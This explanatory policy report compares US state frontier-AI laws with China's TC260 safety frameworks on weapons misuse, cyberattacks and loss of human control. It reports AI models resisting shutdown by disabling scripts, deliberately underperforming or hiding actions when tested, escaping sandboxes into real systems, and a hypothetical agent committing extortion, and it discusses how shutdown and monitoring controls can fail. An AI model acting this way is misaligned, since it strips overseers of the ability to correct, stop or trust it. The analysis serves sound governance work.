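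California's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader version of the definition, which covers foundation models without the threshold of 10^26 operations. An employee who assesses safety risks at a frontier developer is therefore also protected when reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

### New York's earlier test

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as harm that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled, and that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come through either the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

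The 2026 amendment roughly halved the casualty threshold and explicitly added cyberattacks and evasion of control. It also replaced the broad reference to crimes with California's list of four. Manslaughter is not on that list, so a reckless killing that amounted to manslaughter would have met the old test but probably does not meet the new one.

The old version had a separate rule for harm that another person inflicted with the model's help. It applied only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. The amended Act instead uses the words "materially contribute".

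The critical harm threshold was part of a ban on releasing dangerous models, so a lower figure would have blocked more releases. The catastrophic risk threshold determines what a developer must assess and disclose, so the drop from 100 casualties to just over 50 is much less of a burden than it would have been under the ban.

### Weapons in the Chinese texts

In section 3.2.2(c) of Framework 1.0, TC260 describes the misuse of dual-use items and technologies (those with both civilian and military uses). It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that "non-experts" need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same passage covers the design of cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities and can attack a wide range of targets.

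TC260's passage is about what a beginner can do with the model, while the American phrase can be read as a test of how good the help is. The Chinese passage would clearly cover the student growing bacteria. It would also cover a buyer who used a model to find an illegal seller of a finished weapon, because TC260 lists acquisition, while the state laws cover only creation and release. The American wording better fits a model that saved time for a team of professional weapons scientists, since "expert-level assistance" can go to experts too.

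Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes Framework 2.0's warning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and even to make and use them. According to the framework, a model could get this knowledge from its broad training data, which may include the basics of weapons science, or through retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model before it answers, so the model can use papers that were never in its training data.

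Framework 2.0 calls this danger a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", although it concerns people obtaining dangerous knowledge, not an AI system acting on its own. TC260 also warns that such access would undermine existing weapons controls. Sheehan and Singer say the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses.

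*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, reports that TC260 included all the catastrophic risks of the American kind in Framework 3.0, which would mean weapons as well as cyberattacks. The commentary compares the framework with the debate in the US Congress, not with the state laws, so it doesn't settle how closely the framework's wording matches that of the state laws. The framework's fifth principle also includes a general commitment to prevent misuse and malicious use.

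### The remedies for weapons misuse

Framework 1.0 ends with a table of risks and their technical countermeasures, which lists two for the misuse of dual-use technology. Developers and providers should limit a service to what its users need and remove features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction.

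Limiting functions works well for a narrow product. A bank can block its customer service assistant from answering questions about nerve agents without making it less useful. A general chatbot is harder to limit because it is meant to answer questions on almost any subject, including chemistry. Tracing end use depends on the provider seeing what customers do. A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice an account that asks about toxins every day for a month, but it cannot see what happens in the customer's laboratory.

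Framework 1.0 recommends excluding sensitive weapons data from training as a remedy for data risks. The table pairs this recommendation with improper training content and data leakage, not with weapons misuse. Sheehan and Singer describe the exclusion of such data as one of Framework 2.0's countermeasures to the weapons risk, which is a more direct connection than in Framework 1.0.

Excluding data from training is harder to get around than filtering the model's answers. A clever user may talk a model past its refusals, but it is much harder to extract knowledge the model never learned. However, much of the same biology is useful for vaccines and medicine, and TC260 does not specify where to draw the line. Exclusion also does little about retrieval, which Framework 2.0 lists as a separate route to the knowledge, so a developer would need other controls, such as limits on which documents the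 system can search.

A developer that followed TC260's advice would remove some weapons information even if it was already in public journals, but under the state laws the risk from a model repeating that information would not count as catastrophic.

### Cyberattacks from version 1.0 to 3.0

Framework 1.0 treats ordinary cyberattacks separately from cyber weapons. Section 3.2.1(d) covers the use of AI to crack passwords, write malicious code, send phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and scan networks for weaknesses. TC260 was concerned that these uses make attacks easier to carry out and harder to defend against.

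The table's remedy for this risk is a poor fit. It is a mechanism to prevent interference or tampering with a model during operation, which protects the model from attackers. But a criminal who asks for malicious code is using the model as an ordinary customer and has no need to tamper with it. The measures for weapons misuse, limiting functions and tracing end use, would suit this risk better.

In the cybersecurity section of Framework 3.0, TC260 describes three risks. One is that attack skills spread, because someone can now order a complex attack in plain language or even build an autonomous cyber weapon. Another is that defences fall behind, because much security software recognises attacks by fixed rules or samples of known malware, and an AI system that keeps changing its methods can get past it.

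The last is an attack that nobody ordered. An agent with a legitimate task may break rules to complete it, form the intention to attack and breach another system. In severe cases, this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. A box in the text explains that developers give agents access to networks and files and the ability to run programs. If the limits on the agent's behaviour, its isolation and the monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations.

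The risk of AI carrying out cyberattacks without human supervision closely matches the cyberattack item in the state laws. The main difference is that the state laws set a minimum scale of harm and TC260 does not. TC260 also includes the spread of attack skills, which the state definition does not cover when a person directs the attack.

TC260 also warns that the uneven development of AI will upset the balance of cyber capabilities, apparently between countries. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote more openly in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, The Standard reported. If a US government agency used such a model lawfully against Chinese systems, the state laws would exclude the resulting risk.

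### Misused open-weight models

The only problem Framework 1.0 mentions with reusing models is that security flaws in a foundation model can pass to products built on it. Framework 2.0 adds deliberate misuse. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, and quote its warning that such models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

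They find the remedy unsatisfying, with good reason. TC260 recommended only a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. That could help an honest company that unknowingly builds on a defective model, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads a sound model and trains it to write malware. Limiting the model's functions and tracing its end use don't help either once it is running on the criminal's own computer.

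TC260's new Framework 3.0 names prohibited acts in the downloading and use of open-source models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a Chinese television interview. This at least addresses deliberate misuse, but the prohibitions are in a guidance document, and criminals willing to break the law are unlikely to follow guidance.

Under the state laws, publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, so a large developer should consider what others could do with a modified copy. But the definition covers only incidents that involve a frontier model, so it excludes malicious models based on smaller open-weight models. Criminals will often prefer a smaller model because it is cheaper to train further and to run.

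### What each list includes

| Harm | California and New York | TC260's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Expert-level assistance in creation or release | Help to design, make and use them (1.0 and 2.0) |
| Radiological weapons | Named | Not named in the weapons passages of 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Missiles | Not named | Named in 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Cyberattack that a model carries out unsupervised | Named | Described in 3.0 |
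| Cyberattack that people direct with AI help | Outside the cyberattack item | Described in 1.0 and 3.0 |
| Terrorism with conventional weapons | Not named | Covered as a criminal use of AI (1.0) |
| Accidents in energy, transport or finance | Mostly outside | Described in 1.0 |
| Minimum scale | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in one incident | None |

The difference over radiological weapons is probably small in practice, since a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, would fit Framework 1.0's passage on terrorism. The US laws have a larger gap on missiles. A missile with a nuclear warhead would be part of a CBRN attack, but a model that helped a group build conventional missiles would not fall under the weapons item, even if one strike killed 200 people.

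The TC260 framework sets no minimum scale of harm, so it can cover serious harms that the state laws do not, such as a poisoning that kills 12 people. But, as with the Chinese risk grades, a company cannot tell how much harm would justify withholding a model.

### The rest of the Chinese risk list

Catastrophic harm is a small part of TC260's framework. The 26 risks in the closing table of Framework 1.0 can be grouped by subject as follows. The counts are approximate because some risks could fit in more than one group.

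| Subject | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse and uncontrollable AI | 2 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; AI that seizes control |
| Harms that could become catastrophic | 2 | Cyberattacks; failures in energy or transport |
| Information and public opinion | 5 | Illegal content; cognitive warfare |
| Personal data and leaks | 3 | Collection without consent |
| Discrimination and social change | 3 | Biased algorithms; changing views on employment |
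| Foreign trade restrictions | 1 | Loss of access to chips and software |
| Other crime | 1 | Teaching criminal techniques |
| Technical faults and attacks on AI systems | 9 | Hallucinations; hidden backdoors |

Two of the 26 risks TC260 lists, about 8 per cent, are clearly catastrophic. Adding cyberattacks and infrastructure failures raises the share to about 15 per cent. Information and public opinion account for more entries than these four combined. Those entries include "information cocoons", in which personalised services keep showing people what they already like, and cognitive warfare, the use of fake news and automated accounts to influence a population. TC260 also names threats to "ideological security" under content risks.

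Later versions of the Framework are longer. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. Framework 3.0 has 17 inherent risks, four more than 1.0, and at least 11 others in its sections on agents, embodied AI and cybersecurity. OhmyNews lists several subjects in 3.0 that it considers absent from American documents, including harm to cultural diversity, unequal access to AI, and the limits that carbon targets place on computing.

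The entry on foreign trade restrictions is the most unusual from an American point of view. TC260 accuses certain countries of using export controls to obstruct the global AI supply chain and classes the resulting shortages as a safety risk inherent in AI. Framework 1.0 mentions chips, software and tools, and version 3.0 adds services. A chip shortage could make a Chinese hospital's AI system less reliable, so the entry has some connection with safety. But it is mainly a complaint about another government's policy, and an AI developer can do little about it beyond finding other suppliers.

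The number of entries is a weak guide to priorities, because one paragraph on biological weapons could matter more to a regulator than nine on technical faults. Still, Sheehan and Singer say the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, and they do not expect that to change. Brian Tse, founder of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", as The Standard reported.

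The breadth of the Chinese list is useful to a hospital or school choosing an AI product. It is a disadvantage for addressing catastrophic risk, because a developer can work through most of the entries, and improve its product in many ways, without testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

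## Loss of human control over AI in each document

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for example by copying itself to a server they do not know about or disabling the program meant to stop it. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what a person asks, such as explaining nerve agents to a terrorist. TC260 gave loss of control one sentence in 2024 and had made it a main subject of its framework by 2026. California and New York address it in two short items of their definition of catastrophic risk.

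### The last entry in Framework 1.0

TC260 put loss of human control last in its 2024 list of risks, after discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility. The entry, section 3.2.4(c), describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to seize control from humans.

Testers could look for most of these behaviours. For example, a laboratory can put a model in a closed network, leave open a route to another server, and watch whether the model copies its own weights there. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, and a system could do everything else on the list without it. TC260 did not specify whether just one of these behaviours is enough to make an AI system uncontrollable.

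The table at the end of Framework 1.0 gives only one technical countermeasure for loss of human control. AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical information infrastructure and services that affect public safety and health, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". A hospital could use such measures to take a faulty diagnostic system offline. They would not help against a model that had copied itself from a laboratory to rented servers abroad, because they apply where AI is used, not at the developer.

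Under the guidelines, users in key sectors should also keep AI products under human authorisation and control, and should be able to switch quickly to people or older methods after an accident. The closest recommendation for developers is to find alignment algorithms that keep "value and ethical risks" controllable. Alignment means training a model so that its behaviour matches human intentions. TC260 classes loss of control as an ethical risk, but the table does not connect this recommendation to the entry on uncontrollable AI.

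### Circuit breakers and one-click control in Framework 2.0

In 2025, TC260 added a fifth governance principle, which moved loss of human control from the end of the risk list to the front of the document. The principle commits TC260 to strictly preventing uncontrolled risks that could threaten humanity's survival and development, and to always keeping AI under human control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by the military law scholar Li Qiang for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reproduces the principle and related passages in Chinese and English.

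Framework 2.0 keeps the list from 1.0 in its description of the risk and adds a cause. AI might make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence and then begin to acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. After such a leap, tests of earlier models would reveal little about the new one, so developers would need a way to stop a model before they had seen it misbehave.

The measures in 2.0 are more specific than those in 1.0. According to Sheehan and Singer, a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control first and calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", TC260 recommends mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control. A software circuit breaker usually stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit, and one-click control presumably lets a person stop or take over the system with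 a single command.

If a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, a rule of human final decision might require a manager to approve every payment above $10,000. A circuit breaker might block the agent if it made more than 50 payments in an hour. With one-click control, a manager who noticed something odd could halt all payments at once.

Human approval depends on attention, and a manager who approves 400 requests a day will probably approve a bad one. A circuit breaker that measures the wrong thing could miss an agent making 40 fraudulent payments in an hour. One-click control fails if nobody notices the problem or if the agent can block the command. TC260 sensibly recommends combining the three, but a company would still have to choose the limits, decide who may press the button and check that it works.

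Framework 2.0 also calls on developers to test their models regularly for the risk of loss of control. Other measures include monitoring and stronger emergency response, to keep an incident from spreading.

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in 2.0. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, he wrote that TC260 had brought "existential risks" into policy, citing the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Jiang reported that he also read the fifth principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival. Hong is an influential scholar and took these passages literally, but Sheehan and Singer caution that expert commentaries like his are an imperfect guide to later regulation.

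### What the Chinese term covers

Hong put weapons development and uncontrollable AI in the same class, which the Chinese vocabulary makes easy. The usual term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), can describe a car, a crowd or a budget as well as a machine with its own aims. Tsinghua CISS found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. Li proposes that an AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

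Both halves of this definition are broad. For example, a spam filter that deletes an important email has failed to operate as people intended, even though they could easily switch it off.

TC260 uses "loss of control" (*shikong*) for several different things. The English text of Framework 1.0 uses it for the failure of an AI system in transport or finance after improper use or an outside attack. In Framework 2.0, *shikong* appears in the heading of the passage on terrorists who learn about weapons from a model that follows their instructions. In Framework 3.0, the term appears in a passage about robots that work in groups, where the failure of one can spread to the others.

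The Chinese heading of Framework 2.0's passage on self-aware AI uses *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), which means breaking away from human control, rather than *shikong*. The English text in the glossary translates both expressions as "loss of control", so English readers may conclude that both entries are about rogue AI, when one is about terrorists.

Framework 2.0's measure for building consensus on a joint response to "loss-of-control AI risks" covers misuse as well as AI escaping human control. It begins with controls on the end use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings, to prevent misuse, and ends with testing models for loss of control. Counting the whole measure as a response to AI escaping human control would overstate how much TC260 proposed on that subject.

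Searching the American texts for "loss of control" would miss a relevant part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The phrase "loss of control" appears instead in the law's list of incidents that developers must report. An accurate comparison has to match passages by subject. The Chinese passage on weapons corresponds to the American item on CBRN weapons, and the Chinese passage on self-aware AI corresponds to the item on evasion.

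Smaller differences between the Chinese and English texts also matter. In Chinese, TC260 wrote that a leap in intelligence could not be ruled out. Jiang's translation keeps this caution, but the glossary's English states only that AI "may undergo" such a leap. The glossary's English also states that developers "will be required" to test their models, while the Chinese has no word for a requirement. A reader might take this for a legal duty, which a guidance document cannot create. The English weapons passage mistakenly reads "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese.

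Li also borrows two tests of control that courts have used in international law to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. Overall control requires the state to finance, train, equip or support the group and also to help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Effective control requires the state to have given direct orders for the particular acts. The two tests give very different results when applied to an AI system instead of an armed group. A company that builds an agent and plans its work would have overall control of it, even though the agent chooses its own steps. But the company would lack effective control of any step that nobody had ordered, so almost any useful agent would count as out of control from the day it started work.

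### Recorded misbehaviour in Framework 3.0

In Framework 3.0, TC260 began to treat much of the loss-of-control problem as a present concern instead of a future one. The preface states that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems, which then help build the next ones. TC260 considers it an open question whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what people can predict and control, and calls for vigilance. Even without self-aware AI, people could lose control because new systems arrive faster than anyone can test them.

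The risk classification has a new entry on models that behave unexpectedly, listed alongside hallucinations and unreliable safety mechanisms. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system privileges and outside resources without permission, and bypass security. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. After a user told them to shut down, some models kept working by changing or disabling the script that would have ended the session. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models have also broken out of test environments to improve their scores and entered real systems. That last example fits the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, though TC260 names no company.

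TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety tests. If a model can recognise a test and hide an ability, a good result may mean either that the model is safe or that it hid the problem. The regular testing that Framework 2.0 recommended is therefore least reliable for the models that most need it. The shutdown example is also relevant to one-click control, which is useful only if the stop command runs somewhere the model cannot reach.

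In the introduction to its risk list, TC260's version 3.0 still includes AI breaking away from human control among the derivative risks, along with harm to social structures and the environment. It now also covers the subject elsewhere, with misbehaving models under inherent risks and cyberattacks that no one ordered under application risks. This division makes some sense, because a company can fix a badly isolated test environment today but can do much less about a future system that seeks power.

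The fifth principle centred on threats to humanity's survival in the 2025 version, while the 2026 version singles out agents whose behaviour goes out of control. TC260 now calls there for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Law scholar Wen Yuheng told China Daily that agents are receiving attention because what they do in virtual space now has tangible effects in the real world.

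### The appendix on AI agents

Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an opinion column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, lists the stages that TC260 covers: design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and deactivation. According to a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the appendix calls for giving each agent its own identity and only the privileges it needs, having a person approve high-risk operations, and having the operator revoke the agent's credentials and clear leftover processes when it is retired.

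The controls are easiest to follow through an ordinary job. Suppose a company uses an agent to book business trips.

1. The company gives the agent an identity of its own. If the agent worked through an employee's account, an investigator looking at the records could not tell which of them had made a booking.
2. It grants the agent access to the travel calendar and a payment card with a low limit, but not to the payroll or the customer database. If a malicious web page tricks the agent, the attacker gains only what the agent could reach.
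3. It requires a manager's approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large payment.
4. When the company replaces the agent, it cancels the passwords and keys and checks that no copy is still running. Otherwise a forgotten agent could keep its access for months with nobody watching.

These controls do not depend on the model being aligned. The Huxiu column argues more generally that alignment is a soft constraint, while permissions, isolation and auditing are hard boundaries. Alignment is meant to keep a model from proposing harmful actions, but a permission check outside the model can block one that it proposes anyway.

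However, the boundaries are only as secure as the software that enforces them. TC260's examples include models that escaped a test environment by exploiting its flaws. The Standard reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a UK AI Security Institute test sandbox in August 2026. Least privilege reduces the damage from an agent that makes mistakes or is tricked, but it protects less against a model that is good at finding security flaws.

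The appendix also suits a company using an agent better than a laboratory training a new model, because a model that escapes during training has no defined role from which to work out its privileges. A laboratory could still apply the same rules to the agents in its experiments, and the cases in TC260's box are a good reason to do so.

### Evasion and unsupervised crime in the state laws

Two items in the American definition concern loss of control. One covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control, and the other covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or a listed crime without supervision.

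"Evading" suggests that the model gets around a control that somebody has in place, so merely producing a wrong answer does not count. Because of the word "or", it is enough for the model to evade the control of either the developer or the user. If an agent evaded the developer's monitoring on a user's instructions, it would have evaded its developer's control even though it was still obeying its user.

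The item on evading control has less effect on open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over the copies, so a copy can evade only the control of the person who runs it. If that person deliberately let the copy run without restrictions, there would be little control left to evade. The item on unsupervised crimes would cover some of these cases, because it applies whether or not anybody tried to control the model.

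That item covers a failure to supervise, even if the operator could have stopped the model at any time. For example, an investment fund might tell an agent to raise returns, then leave its work unchecked for a week. The agent threatens to publish stolen data unless several companies pay. The fund could still have turned the agent off, but nobody was supervising it, and its conduct would be extortion if a person had done it. In TC260's terms, the agent broke rules to reach its goal.

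Neither item refers to self-awareness or the pursuit of power. A developer has to assess only what its model might do, which makes the American wording easier to apply than the passages in Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0. The box in Framework 3.0 is similar because it also describes behaviour. The state laws deal with deception separately, as an incident that a developer must report.

### The effect of requiring mass harm

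Both items count only if the model could contribute to an incident above the casualty or damage thresholds. For example, a model that copies itself to an outside server and then does nothing has evaded its developer's control, but that alone does not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

The statutes do not settle whether a developer must treat a model's possible escape as a catastrophic risk before it happens. One careful developer might reason that a capable model beyond anyone's reach could do almost anything later, so every escape creates a material risk of mass harm. Another might reply that nobody can foresee a particular incident from an escaped copy that sits idle. A developer that waits for evidence of a specific attack would probably act too late, since the purpose of control is to be able to act once the evidence appears.

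The harm threshold helps exclude trivial faults. A chatbot that keeps apologising after a user tells it to stop is literally outside the user's control. Without a minimum level of harm, the item on evasion could cover many such faults, and they would fill developers' published assessments.

The single-incident requirement leaves out gradual loss of control. Banks, ministries and armies might hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time, without any deadly incident, until people no longer understood the systems well enough to take the decisions back. TC260's passages on AI seeking power come closer to covering this, but they describe an AI that tries to take control rather than people giving it away. Framework 2.0's rule that people should keep the final decision would address gradual loss more directly.

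California's SB 53 requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This matters because a model can misbehave during testing or internal work, long before any customer has access to it.

### Where the texts agree

The table applies the definitions to six events. The answers for the state laws assume that the model is above the computing threshold.

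| Event | California and New York | TC260's framework |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent steals $2 billion in one cyberattack | Covered as an unsupervised attack and theft | Described in 3.0 as an autonomous cyberattack |
| A model copies itself to an outside server and stays idle | Covered only if mass harm is a foreseeable and material risk | Self-replication named in 1.0 and 2.0 |
| A model disables its shutdown script in a test | Same | Described in 3.0 |
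| Terrorists use an obedient model to make a nerve agent | Covered by the weapons item | Called loss of control over knowledge in 2.0 |
| People gradually hand over decisions that they cannot take back | Outside, because there is no single incident | Addressed by the rule of human final decision in 2.0 |
| A fault spreads through warehouse robots and injures 60 workers | Mostly outside, because a fault is neither evasion nor a listed crime | Described in 3.0 among the risks of robots working in groups |

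The texts overlap most on cyberattacks that AI carries out without human supervision. They also all treat a model escaping its developer's control and killing many people as a disaster, but TC260's framework would count the escape itself as a harm, while the state laws would cover only the harm that might follow.

The documents may also differ over whose control matters. The state laws refer to control by a developer or a user, usually a private party. TC260 refers to human control without specifying whose. Sheehan and Singer describe a fear of AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's", meaning the Chinese Communist Party's. OhmyNews goes further and argues that AI risk for China means technology escaping the order of state and society.

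The framework supports this reading only in part. Chinese officials would worry about a chatbot that faithfully spread forbidden political content for its owner, but TC260 lists such content as a separate risk, not as loss of human control. The examples of misbehaviour in version 3.0 would also alarm an American laboratory.

### Whether the Chinese passages are symbolic

Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that Beijing might be giving real weight to what had been "predominantly symbolic rhetoric on safety". Whether this is true of loss of control depends on the measures attached to each passage about it, and the answer differs across the framework's three versions.

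The passage on loss of control in Framework 1.0 was largely symbolic. TC260 described an AI that seizes control from humans and recommended emergency measures for the hospitals and ministries that use AI, but it proposed no specific precaution for the laboratories where such a system would first appear.

This criticism applies much less to Framework 2.0. It calls for human final decision, circuit breakers and one-click control, which engineers can build and inspectors can check. These measures still have no limits, deadlines or named person responsible, and a company can ignore them without penalty. Framework 3.0 goes further because its controls on agents address failures that have already happened and apply from an agent's design to its retirement.

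Other official actions suggest that the concern is real. The Standard reported that a May 2026 policy from three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and that officials had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. However, according to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI in Framework 3.0 includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These provisions are diplomatic messages and have little to do with whether people can switch off a model.

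Unlike China's framework, the two US state laws are legally binding, but neither requires a circuit breaker, an off switch or a retirement procedure. California came closest with SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement but was vetoed. Under the current laws, large developers choose their own controls.

TC260 recommends more specific controls than the state laws require, but the states can penalise large developers that ignore their published plans. The mandatory Chinese standard could combine specific controls with enforcement if it required companies to show that an off switch still works on an agent that tries to disable it. Requiring only an off switch would not address the problem of agents disabling it, which TC260 described in its box.

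## What developers must do before and after releasing a model

Under the state laws, most of a large frontier developer's duties depend on a frontier AI framework that the company writes itself. The company must publish this framework, follow it and keep it up to date. When it releases a model, it must also summarise the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. TC260 instead gives developers and operators practical advice about testing, data security and running a system safely.

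The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but companies have until 1 January 2028 to meet the heaviest requirements in the Illinois law, the framework and a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### What the frontier AI framework must address

The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that the document must cover:

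1. how the company uses national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them;
3. the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
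5. its use of outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. how it updates the framework, and when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report;
7. its protection of unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures staff carry out these processes;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

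The second, third and fourth subjects make up most of a typical plan. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might set its threshold at the point where untrained volunteers complete a harmless laboratory procedure twice as often with the model as with a search engine. If a new model crossed that threshold, the developer might add a filter for dangerous questions and pay outsiders to try to get around it. A committee would then review the results of both tests before approving the release. The statute requires the developer to describe its approach to each step, but the developer chooses the test, the threshold and the filter.

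Large developers wrote plans of this kind before any law required them. Google DeepMind, for example, describes its Frontier Safety Framework as a set of protocols for detecting when a model reaches certain capability levels, with mitigation plans prepared in advance. California's legislature found that the major companies already did this voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

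The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the ten subjects almost word for word. New York's list is also the same, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter in requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. One general paragraph on outside testing might be enough in California but harder to defend in New York. Companies will probably publish a single document for all three states, so New York's wording could affect what Californians read. Morrison Foerster nonetheless calls the frameworks required by California and New York identical, and the difference may have little effect unless New York's regulators insist on it.

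All three states require a review at least once a year. If a company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The report on each new model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version, which companies of any size must publish, has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

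A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put these summaries in a system card, the document many laboratories already publish about a model's tests and limitations. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check the claims more easily.

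The report is of limited use as a warning because a company can publish it on the day of release. Independent researchers may have no chance to question the results before millions of people are using the model. Outside testers can still get early access, since giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it.

The number of reports also depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which each company defines for itself under the sixth subject of the framework. A company that upgrades its model every month could require a new report only after a large increase in training computation, while another could require one whenever a model's score on a dangerous-capability test rises by a tenth. The second company would publish far more reports, even if their models improved at the same rate.

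### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Internal use does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger a transparency report. But a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use, by default every three months.

In California, the company can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, the company can propose another schedule, but the state has to agree to it.

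A model that went into internal use on 2 January might first appear in a summary at the end of March. The state therefore learns about risks that already exist inside the company and has no chance to object beforehand. The wording also leaves a gap, because a company must summarise "any assessment" and one that made none would have nothing to send. However, a company's framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, so a company that never assessed it would probably be breaking its own framework.

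These summaries are confidential, and the three states exempt them from their public records laws. The public can read how a company plans to manage internal risk, but not what the company found. Secrecy makes some sense, since a summary might describe a weakness that an attacker could use, but it means that no outsider except the state can check the company's findings.

### False statements and redactions

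The laws also forbid a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. For example, a laboratory that ran competent tests and announced that its model could not help make a nerve agent would not break the law merely because a later test proved it wrong, but it would if its own tests had already shown that the model could help.

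Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. For example, a company might remove the name of a bacterium from a test description and say it did so for public safety. Readers will find a trade-secret redaction much harder to judge, because they cannot tell whether a missing number was commercially valuable or just embarrassing.

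### New York's disclosure statement

From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contacts for official enquiries, and its owners. A privately held company must name everyone who holds 5 per cent or more, or held that much in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 per cent.

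The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Illinois has a similar requirement that also starts in 2027, but companies there must renew every year.

The rule resembles a licence in that operating without a statement is illegal, but the statement covers the company's identity and nothing about the safety of its models. China's pre-launch filing for public AI services, a binding procedure separate from TC260's framework, is closer to a real check before release.

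New York may also expand developers' duties without a new statute. Morrison Foerster notes that the office can make rules, including rules that require more reporting or publication to further safety and transparency.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside check of a company's compliance. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to do this every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. California's legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

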